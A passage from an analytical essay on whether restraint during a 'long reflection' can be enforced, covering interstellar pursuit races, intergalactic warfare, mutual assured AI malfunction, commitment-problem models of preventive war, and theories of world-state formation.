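*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) examines the pursuit of criminals through space. It assumes that future people can expand their industry to use whatever resources they find, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. On those assumptions, any reasonably large group with spacecraft could escape fairly easily by leaving at a significant fraction of the speed of light. A powerful group could prevent this by expanding first and claiming the places where fugitives might go. That would be a poor way to protect a long reflection, because the enforcers would have to settle other galaxies to stop anyone else from settling them.

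A runaway with a head start does not always arrive first. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg shows that a ship launched later overtakes an earlier one before the destination if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

L is the distance in light years, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later ships as fractions of the speed of light (c), and d is the delay between launches in years. The left side is the travel time the faster ship saves. A ship at 0.5c takes 20 years to reach a star 10 light years away and one at 0.9c takes about 11, so the pursuers have almost nine years to leave.

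| Distance | Runaway's speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start the pursuer can make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 0.5c | 0.9c | 9 years |
| 10 light years | 0.9c | 0.95c | 7 months |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 0.9c | 0.95c | 146,000 years |
| 1 billion light years | 0.9c | 0.95c | 58 million years |
| 1 billion light years | 0.99c | 0.999c | 9 million years |

These figures ignore the expansion of the universe, which makes long journeys longer. Even so, they suggest that pursuers could overtake a ship launched towards a distant galaxy, provided they can build a faster one and know where the first is going. If it might be heading for any of a million galaxies, they would have to send a ship to each.

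Sandberg finds that the side with more resources wins a race if each side can see what the other is doing. The richer side sends probes of the same mass to the same places as its rival and uses its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer side could concentrate on a few targets and send fewer, faster probes, but the richer side could respond by doing the same. This is encouraging for enforcement, since a coalition of nearly all the powers on Earth would usually be richer than one defector.

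A side that starts with less can still arrive first by gathering resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to fly straight to a destination 200 light years away, and arrives in 240 years. A weaker group flying straight there would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster flight, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend at least 7 years gathering resources, but it can't spend more than 40 because the other group's lead would become too large. A coalition could use this method to catch a runaway, but it would have to settle other stars, and the runaway could use the same method.

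Stealth weakens the result about resources. A poorer group that expects to lose an open race has a reason to leave early and secretly, and the coalition cannot match a launch it has not noticed. Speed also has a practical limit. Sandberg estimates that friction with interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. If both sides travel at the highest speed their ships can survive, extra resources no longer help and the side that left first arrives first.

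The reachability horizon sets another limit, because a runaway that settles beyond it is safe from anything launched later. But it gives a runaway very little protection from pursuers whose ships are equally fast, since only about three galaxies pass out of reach each year. Slower ships can reach much less. According to Sandberg, the expansion of the universe limits a ship that accelerates once to half the speed of light to about 4 billion light years, roughly a quarter as far as light can travel. Most runaways would therefore settle somewhere that others could still reach, and the pursuers would have to decide what to do when they arrived.

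### Fighting over a settled galaxy

Wiblin (2026) presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's 2025 analysis of war between galaxies. Millidge imagines two neighbouring civilisations that each control the energy of an entire galaxy and have developed every useful technology physics allows. He considers three kinds of weapon and concludes that the defender has a large advantage.

Lasers would give no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the attack. If an attacker could combine the output of a whole galaxy, the beam would carry about 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But an attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random.

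Missiles could correct their aim as they approached, but defenders would have time to see them. A missile travelling from Andromeda at 0.9c would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders would only need to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. Invasion ships would have to slow down on arrival, visible for thousands of years, and then fight an opponent with all its industry close by.

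On this analysis, an attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain, so each galaxy would stay with whoever settled it first. A securely established power need not fear conquest from other galaxies, so it has less reason to expand in self-defence. But a runaway that reaches an empty galaxy first can probably keep it permanently, which gives it more reason to break the restraint.

Enforcers would not be fighting for profit, so they might attack even though conquest is unprofitable. Wiblin makes an exception for attackers who want to destroy the other side as an end in itself. A coalition determined to uphold a rule might be similarly willing to accept losses, but it would have to stay willing for millions of years.

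The advantage also depends on the defender being advanced and well prepared, which a newly arrived colony would not be. Sandberg cites an estimate that settlers would need about 40 years before they could use the resources around them. But light from a colony in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and by then the colony might have spread across that whole galaxy. To reach the colony while it was weak, pursuers would have to set out before they knew it had landed.

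Readers of Wiblin's transcript also suggested that attackers might hide their missiles or send too many for any defence to stop. One reader suggested that a civilisation with a billion-year lead could win by numbers alone. But in a conflict over restraint, the runaway would probably have the numbers, because it would have been growing while everyone else waited. Those who waited would also be easy to hit as long as they lived on planets with predictable orbits. A strong enough runaway could deter punishment by threatening the Earth. Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly scatter backups of civilisation around the solar system within 1,000 years, which would reduce this danger without sending anything to another galaxy.

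Punishment is much more practical within the solar system. Nautilus describes an argument by Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, that mutual assured destruction could keep the peace between planets. Space habitats are fragile, and one large hole in a colony's airtight dome could kill thousands of people. A colony on Mars therefore could not safely start a war until its inhabitants made the whole planet habitable.

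The threat of punishment stops working against an actor who is far enough away. In the repeated game, powers with a discount factor of 0.999 held back only if punishment came within 692 years. News of an offence has to reach the enforcers, and their response then has to travel back, so even at the speed of light, punishment would arrive too late for anyone more than 346 light years away.

### Would distant colonies threaten those who waited?

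An escape might only deprive the others of some galaxies, or it might put them in danger, depending on how separated civilisations would behave. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers in space would become many different species, with their own cultures, politics and religions, and that the result would be what Hobbes called "warre", a condition in which people live in constant fear of attack even when nobody is fighting. If Torres is right, every group that escaped would be a lasting threat to the people who had stayed behind.

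The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that beings who no longer reproduce biologically would probably lose them. He also thinks interstellar war would be extremely difficult logistically. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in intelligence and supplies, and could destroy whatever an invader hoped to seize. A civilisation that wanted more resources could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere, and one that wanted to spread its beliefs could do so more easily by radio.

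Ćirković is also sceptical of the weapons that Torres fears. Scattering all the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. Even then, the attack would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the victims time to prepare.

Ćirković's argument about logistics is stronger than his argument about evolution. Rivals who don't enjoy fighting can still fight because they cannot trust each other's promises, and in Hanson's model selection could continue among colonists of any kind. Ćirković accepts that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect it to lead to war. His case is strongest for distant colonies. He compares delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars to those ancient empires dealt with, and says that only delays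 of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes.

The logistics that make it hard for distant colonies to conquer others also make it hard for others to punish them. Ćirković's point about plunder does not protect a runaway completely. If an enforcer only wanted to stop the runaway from using a galaxy, a runaway that burned its own resources in self-defence would partly achieve the enforcer's aim, though the galaxy would still be lost to everyone else.

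Ćirković also objects that if diversity inevitably leads to war, the same argument would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies can reach each other far more easily. Keeping everyone on Earth would not by itself make them peaceful, but there the powers can inspect, bargain and retaliate. Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce cooperation disappears over large distances, so settlers who leave without good rules could cause enormous waste. He cites an argument that using resources early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

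### Stopping a winner before it wins

An actor could also put itself beyond punishment without leaving the Earth. Writers on AI worry most that an actor would do this with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that got it first might be able to disable its rivals' weapons and ignore their threats. It could then set the world's values permanently.

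Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would act before this happened. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishment, MAIM relies mainly on denial, because retaliation might no longer be possible once a rival had superintelligence.

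Rivals would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, cite an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, as an example of a forbidden step. They say most projections suggest this would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground.

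Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance. If each side knows the other may strike on such evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

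The forbidden step is also hard to define. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A developer could hand the remaining work to them a little at a time, and any single change might seem too minor to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

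Sabotage may also do no more than slow a project down. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that developers whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not seen an exercise in which this halted development.

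Repeated delays can keep a developer from succeeding only if the sabotage almost always works. If it stopped nine attempts in ten, a developer who tried seven times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. With one attempt a year, sabotage at that rate might protect a period of reflection lasting two or three years but would be unlikely to protect one lasting decades.

Three political scientists at the research organisation RAND raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state therefore has little to lose by trying. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state and an attempt uses 10 units of resources. If failure has no other consequences, the state will hold back only if its chance of success is below 10%. If its rivals would respond to a failed attempt with sanctions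 that do 40 units of damage, it will hold back whenever the chance is below about 36%. Denial can therefore be much less reliable if rivals also punish failed attempts.

Rivals may not be willing to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the threatened state can deter sabotage too. If China attacked American data centres, it would risk a nuclear response, and its leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

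According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM also needs AI projects to have security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI, but weak enough for other states to see what is going on and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better defences could make cyberattacks and other sabotage useless. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

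Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would prevent a destabilising bid for "some years", until states could move to a system with inspections. They also argue that it would be useful against a state determined to go ahead, because that state would have to spend resources on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. For a long reflection, then, MAIM is at best a way to reach some other arrangement. It does have one advantage over threats of retaliation, since rivals can sabotage a project without proving who was responsible for it and can remain anonymous themselves.

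An actor with superintelligence might still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from an opponent with superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney also think states could probably keep enough weapons safe to retaliate. But a threat to start a nuclear war is more credible as a response to an attack than as a response to a gradual takeover, in which no single step seems worth dying to reverse.

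### Before a launch and after it

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table restates them, with an assessment of how well deterrence would meet them in two cases: a bid for superintelligence and preparations to send a probe to another galaxy.

| Condition | Bid for superintelligence | Preparations to launch a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, because progress is gradual | Yes, if the line covers every suitable launcher |
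| Others can see when somebody crosses it | Poorly, without inspections | Well if launchers are large, poorly if they are small |
| Everyone knows where it is | Hard to define | Fairly easy to define |
| The others can carry out their threat | They can delay a project, but perhaps not stop it | Yes, while the launcher is within reach |
| They are willing to do so | Doubtful if the offender has nuclear weapons | Doubtful for the same reason |
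| The threat outweighs the prize | Only if success is unlikely | Only if success is unlikely |
| The offender responds to costs and benefits | Usually, though fear may make leaders reckless | Usually, but not if it cares only about distant galaxies |

Denial looks more promising against probes than against superintelligence, at least while a launch needs large equipment. For AI, Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. A ban on launchers or self-copying machines would draw a similarly early line for probes.

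Sandberg's overtaking condition suggests a second line of defence. The powers could keep a very fast ship ready to overtake any probe that got away and reach its destination first. A ship that could stop a settler from using a galaxy could probably settle the galaxy itself, so whoever controlled the ship would have the means to break the ban. The powers would need to control it jointly, as in Deudney's nuclear union.

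If a state launches a probe that gets away, other powers can still punish the state because it still has cities, trade, territory and leaders on Earth. They could seize its foreign assets, remove its government, and cancel its share in any later division of resources. The government would suffer this punishment within years, long before its probe reached even the nearest large galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away.

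The usual temptation to forgive a past offence would be weaker if other states were watching to see whether they could get away with their own launch.

How well the threat deters a defector depends on what the defector values. It should deter most leaders who expect to live out their lives on Earth, but it would do much less to deter a ruler who could send a copy of his own mind with the probe. It would hardly deter an AI system that valued every star equally, because the system would lose only the sun, out of about 10^22 stars that Sandberg estimates are within reach. A group that left together and cared about nobody at home would have nothing on Earth for the others to threaten. The others could deter such a group only by convincing it that they would stop it before it left or reach its destination first.

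## Can agreements survive large shifts in power?

If two powers are evenly matched when they agree to wait, each can punish the other for preparing to launch a probe. If one of them later grows much stronger, it can launch anyway or demand new terms, and the other can do little to stop it. The power that is falling behind may foresee this and fight while it still has a chance of winning.

### The commitment problem

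In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explained how two states can end up at war even if they agree about how strong each is and both would prefer a peaceful deal. A rising power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining power attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to invade.

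Suppose A is rising and B is declining. They are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, which might be control of the Earth's orbits, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize forever. A's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. War costs each side c once, and δ is again the value today of one point next year. If B attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If B waits, A can give it the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year, A could get p₂/(1 − δ) − c by fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves at most (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) + c for B. B therefore attacks if

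(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) + c], which simplifies to δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ²)

If A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 80% and the discount factor δ is 0.95, B attacks unless war would cost it more than about 4.7 times the value of holding the whole prize for a year. This threshold assumes that A will later concede everything it credibly can. In Fearon's version, A takes as much as it can get once it is strong, which raises the threshold to 13 times that value.

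In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when, within one period, power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

Patience helped powers cooperate in the repeated game, but here it makes war more likely, because a war would harm B once, while its decline would harm it forever.

| δ | War cost needed to stop B attacking if A's chance rises from 30% to 80% | Highest chance A can reach without provoking B, if war costs 2 |
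|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 25 | 34% |
| 0.999 | 250 | 30.4% |

The very patient powers that seemed best suited to a long reflection would thus tolerate almost no change in their relative strength. The result depends on the assumption that a war's costs are temporary. Powell also considers wars that permanently destroy a fraction d of the prize. Very patient powers then fight only if

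Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. For a rise of 50 percentage points, B attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of the prize.

A declining power could also break the restraint without fighting anyone, by launching in secret. Suppose it values resources linearly and the launch would win it either everything or nothing. If its decline cuts the share it expects after the wait from 50% to 20%, the minimum chance of success that would justify the launch also falls from 50% to 20%.

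### America's nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was in B's position. It alone had nuclear weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Some Americans wanted to strike first, and some still did after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and a week later President Truman told the public that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

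President Eisenhower considered the question again in 1953. In a letter that Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". His government nevertheless rejected preventive war as policy at the end of 1954. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, since a state may fight to avoid paying it forever. This cost is also a problem for agreements that must last through a long wait. If δ is 0.99, spending 5% of each year's prize on guarding against a rival costs as much in total as losing five years' worth of the prize at once.

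One reason no attack came is that the United States was not confident of winning. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30–40% without making it surrender, and that Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe. American officials also expected the shift in power to come later than it did. Shortly before the first Soviet atomic test, American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for it. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, gave moral and military reasons for ruling one out.

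Military reasons alone could explain the decision not to attack. Suppose the American chance of a decisive victory was going to fall only from 50% to 40%. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, attacking would be a mistake if the losses exceeded about 0.7 years' worth of the prize. But there were also moral objections to attacking, and we can't tell from this case whether they would have prevented an attack that looked easy.

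The world did not end when the Soviet Union got the bomb, and Gwern observes in *Colder Wars* that calls for a first strike now seem foolish. Nuclear weapons may even have solved the commitment problem for a time. If war would permanently destroy half of everything, then by Powell's condition an attack would be worthwhile only if the shift in power, Δ, were greater than 1, which is impossible.

AI could break an agreement between two powers, A and B, by making a future war less destructive for the stronger side. Suppose a war today would destroy half the prize they are competing for and B would have a 70% chance of winning, so B would get 35% of the prize on average. If A will soon have a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys only 5% of the prize, A could expect about 90% from fighting and can't credibly promise B more than about 10%. A very patient B would then attack now, despite the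 destruction.

### How well the theory fits other cases

Fearon's main example of preventive motives is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it support Slav movements in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push too hard there in order to avoid war. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise would not have been credible. This logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it produced the war alone, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

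Other wars fit Fearon's and Powell's models less well. Monteiro and Debs point out in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that under these models a rising state should keep the peace while its power grows. Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War, yet both went to war. A treaty therefore can't assume that only declining members are dangerous.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the model, because a monopolist's chance of winning is at its highest and can only fall as others catch up. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival based on a forecast.

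Leaders must also believe the forecast. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND work that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI might become could make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is ahead and both expect to win.

### Slowing the shift

A slower rise gives B more good years before it has to make concessions. Suppose a war's losses equal two years' worth of the prize, and A's chance of winning climbs from 30% to 80% in equal yearly steps. With a δ of 0.95, B attacks if the climb takes ten years or less. If it takes 11, B doesn't attack, provided A lets B have most of the prize in the meantime. With a δ of 0.99, the climb has to take about a century to prevent an attack.

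AI may move much faster than either. A chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent a long time developing new strategic ideas and ways to talk to each other, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Limits on computing power could slow a rise from months to years. That might be enough for governments that think in decades, but not for an AI-run power with a δ near 1.

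### Sharing the gains

If each side would lose two years' worth in a war and δ is 0.95, B expects 12 points from attacking now and at most 6.7 from peace. A expects 4 points from a war now and 13.3 from peace. A would gladly give B the missing 5.3 points, but it doesn't have that many this year, and B doesn't believe A will hand them over later.

Faster growth does not necessarily make peace more attractive. If the prize would grow only in peace, B prefers peace once the prize is about 2.4 times as large. But if the winner of a war would enjoy the same growth, B has even more to gain by attacking. B would be less tempted to attack if its utility were logarithmic, as Drexler assumes.

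A can do better by sharing the source of its strength. In the example, B would not attack if A's chance of winning stayed below about 52%. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A leading AI power could similarly give others chips or access to its best models. But sharing models would also give dangerous abilities to more actors, all of whom the treaty would then have to restrain.

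### Hostages and reassurance

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, or "trample" them. They use "restraint" to mean something narrower than abstaining from all irreversible actions, but a rival that expects to be trampled has little reason to honour any agreement to wait.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. In the "power shift problem", penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. In the "type shift problem", a country's intentions change because new leaders take office or the prospect of dominance tempts the old ones.

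Making a sacrifice now to show good faith does not help much. An aggressive government would make the same sacrifice, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war until it is strong enough to dominate. Public promises are better in principle because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that no longer needs others may not care about its reputation with them.

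A hostage gives the stronger power something concrete to lose. In the running example, A would have to put up something worth at least 5.6 years of the whole prize, which it would lose if it broke the deal. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over. It could use the chips remotely, so it would never need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to recapture the chips, though it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. It might also have enough chips at home by then to do without the ones abroad.

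Handing over a hostage can also shift power. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Chips placed in a rival's territory could also strengthen that rival, so a neutral host would be safer.

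Patell and Guest also consider weapons that work only in self-defence. A missile could disable itself on entering another country's airspace, and would only need to track its own location to do so. A weapon that unlocked only after an enemy attack would have to detect whether one had happened, and either side might try to fool it. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no unrestricted weapons in reserve.

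They conclude that reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States would both gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them. It is easier if rivals have doubts, which is more realistic. In the example, B attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 44% likely, so measures that lower its estimate from 60% to 40% could prevent a war even though the shift could still happen.

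### Vetoes

A veto can prevent a large shift in power, so nobody has to trust the winner afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty under which large permitted training runs need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either country could then block a run by the other that would leave it behind.

The veto holds only if a country that ignores it gains little before the others respond. If a forbidden training run takes six months to produce a decisive advantage, the others have time to cut off chips or sabotage the data centre, but if it takes a week, inspectors might discover the violation too late for anyone to stop it. Vetoes also favour whoever is ahead when the treaty begins, because the leader can block anyone who tries to catch up. Before signing, a lagging power might demand a guaranteed right to close the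 gap.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will rise

Forethought's proposal to divide resources in advance would make bargaining easier but would not solve enforcement, because the eventual winner would have as much reason to break an early agreement as a recent one.

If the parties act early, they can still make each other accept checks that will work later. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention along these lines for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI enormously speeds up technological development, including the development of AI itself. Experts would use technical benchmarks to decide when it had begun. The United States would promise in advance that, at that point, it would pause frontier AI development for one month and host the convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in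 space and the rights of digital beings.

MacAskill wants the threshold for the convention to come late enough that leaders take the danger seriously, but early enough that no country has far more power than the rest. At that point, threats to steal AI models, withhold essential equipment or retaliate with nuclear weapons would still matter. The convention could restrict claims to space resources, or be extended if the delegates needed longer, so it might begin a long reflection.

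The United States would give up little by pausing only if its lead is well over a month. A larger problem is that it might soon be strong enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might comply anyway, since it would lose little by complying compared with its enormous gains in wealth. He adds that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as requiring all further AI development to go through an international project.

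The second reply is more convincing, because the first relies on the kind of promise that Fearon thinks rivals will not believe. A month is probably enough time to sign a treaty, but hardly enough to move chips abroad, install switches and train inspectors. Governments would therefore need to put these measures in place before the threshold, and could use the month to settle who controlled them. The physical checks planned for the AGI coalition are one possible model.

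### Freezing relative power without freezing growth

A declining power's decision to attack depends on its chance of winning, which need not change if everyone grows at the same rate. Suppose two economies start at 100 units each, one growing by 10% a year and the other by 5%. After a year they have 110 and 105. If the faster-growing one transfers 2.5 units to the other, about 2.3% of its total, both have 107.5. Transferring the same share every year would keep them equal while both grew by 7.5% a year.

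Small yearly transfers are also easier to enforce than one large promise. A power that skipped a payment would gain only a slight advantage before the other power noticed, so the threat to stop cooperating would still work, as it does in the repeated game. If the faster economy had to share its growth, it would have less reason to invest, but it would still keep half of its extra gains.

The scheme works best if strength grows smoothly along with wealth. But a single invention might let one side disable the other's nuclear weapons even if their economies were the same size. The powers could try to ban dangerous abilities in AI systems while letting the systems do other work. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because a system that is good at general research can contribute to weapons research without being designed for it. They mention proposals for hardware that would limit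 what chips can do, but the technology may take several years to develop.

Another approach lets strength grow unevenly while making it less useful for attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. RAND's 2026 "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without limiting the pace of AI progress. In the running example, B would have no reason to attack if better defences kept A's chance of winning at 50% while A's economy tripled.

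Defences that protect B's territory would not stop A from sending probes to empty galaxies. The powers would also need joint control of launchers, as in Deudney's union, to preserve the restraint as well as the peace. The restraint could then survive any growth in A's economy, as long as A still depended on B to launch anything.

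## Will a single agency form whatever anyone prefers?

Joint control of launchers lasts only as long as there are several powers to share it. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Someone can accept the hypothesis and still think a singleton is unnecessary for restraint or would be a disaster. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

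Bostrom gives three main reasons to expect a single agency to form. First, people have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. Second, new technologies such as reliable lie detection and AI may make it easier to control large populations. Third, an actor with a decisive lead in AI, or in building things molecule by molecule, could stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom adds that a catastrophe could speed the process, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

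### The long trend towards fewer states

In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, the political scientist Wendt (2015) cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago. It now has fewer than 200. Wendt argues that a sceptic has to explain why this consolidation would stop. It might stop at two last states that balance each other forever, but he finds that implausible.

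A simple count gives a tiny island state the same weight as China. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, use an "effective number" of states instead, a measure that political scientists usually apply to parties. The standard formula is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one state's share of the world's land or people. If one state held half the land and five others held a tenth each, N would be 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. Taagepera and Nemčok find that this number has fallen exponentially for 5,000 years. If the trend continued, it would reach one around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population.

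The 1,300 years between those dates suggest that we can learn little about timing from the trend. The decline also has to stop eventually, because N can't fall below one, and it might stop at two or three.

The trend has also reversed before. The world had 125 countries in 1820 and only 54 about a century later, but the number then more than tripled as empires broke up. Trade grew enormously before the First World War, alongside conquest and larger countries, and again after the Second, alongside international institutions whose members stayed independent. Economic integration can therefore continue without producing a single state.

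### Wendt's struggle for recognition

A mechanism would be better evidence than a trend, and Wendt (2003) proposes one in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. His world state would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and even let them keep national armies under its authority.

Wendt starts from the arms race among states that must protect themselves. As their weapons improve, war becomes more destructive and a common authority more useful. He concedes that this is not enough to produce a world state, because nuclear deterrence can make rivalry bearable and states may not trust one another enough to give up their independence, even if all would benefit.

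Wendt thinks the remaining cause is the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to accept that they have standing and rights, and they will sometimes die for it. A conqueror can force its subjects to show respect, but forced respect is worth little, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. He therefore expects any order based on unequal recognition to break down eventually. He describes five stages, though the world may go through them unevenly or skip some.

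| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits; each may conquer the others | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars | Wars become costlier, and people do not want to die in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
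| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any member can leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | A common authority that enforces these duties | Wendt expects it to be stable |

A treaty among powers to restrain one another resembles Wendt's fourth stage. He objects that each state at that stage keeps the right to change its mind, so everyone else's safety depends on its goodwill. He admits that great powers have the least reason to give up this right, but he expects destructive weapons to spread to small states and groups until even the great powers prefer enforceable law. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years.

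In *Wendt's violation of the constructivist project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon replies that very little in politics is inevitable, because people can choose. Wendt's theory is also hard to test, because he counts both the fall in the number of states and its rise since 1945 as evidence for it. He explains the rise by arguing that peoples need recognition as separate nations before they will join something larger.

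The step involving the great powers seems the weakest. A great power that feared small groups with terrible weapons might submit to a common law, but it might instead watch and disarm everyone else. AI could make that surveillance and disarmament much easier. It could also undermine Wendt's claim that a world empire would fall apart unless it treated its subjects as equals, because that claim depends on subjects being able to make repression hard to sustain.

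### What the theories of international relations predict

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that three leading schools of international relations theory point towards a "world system of governance". They define this as global institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier.

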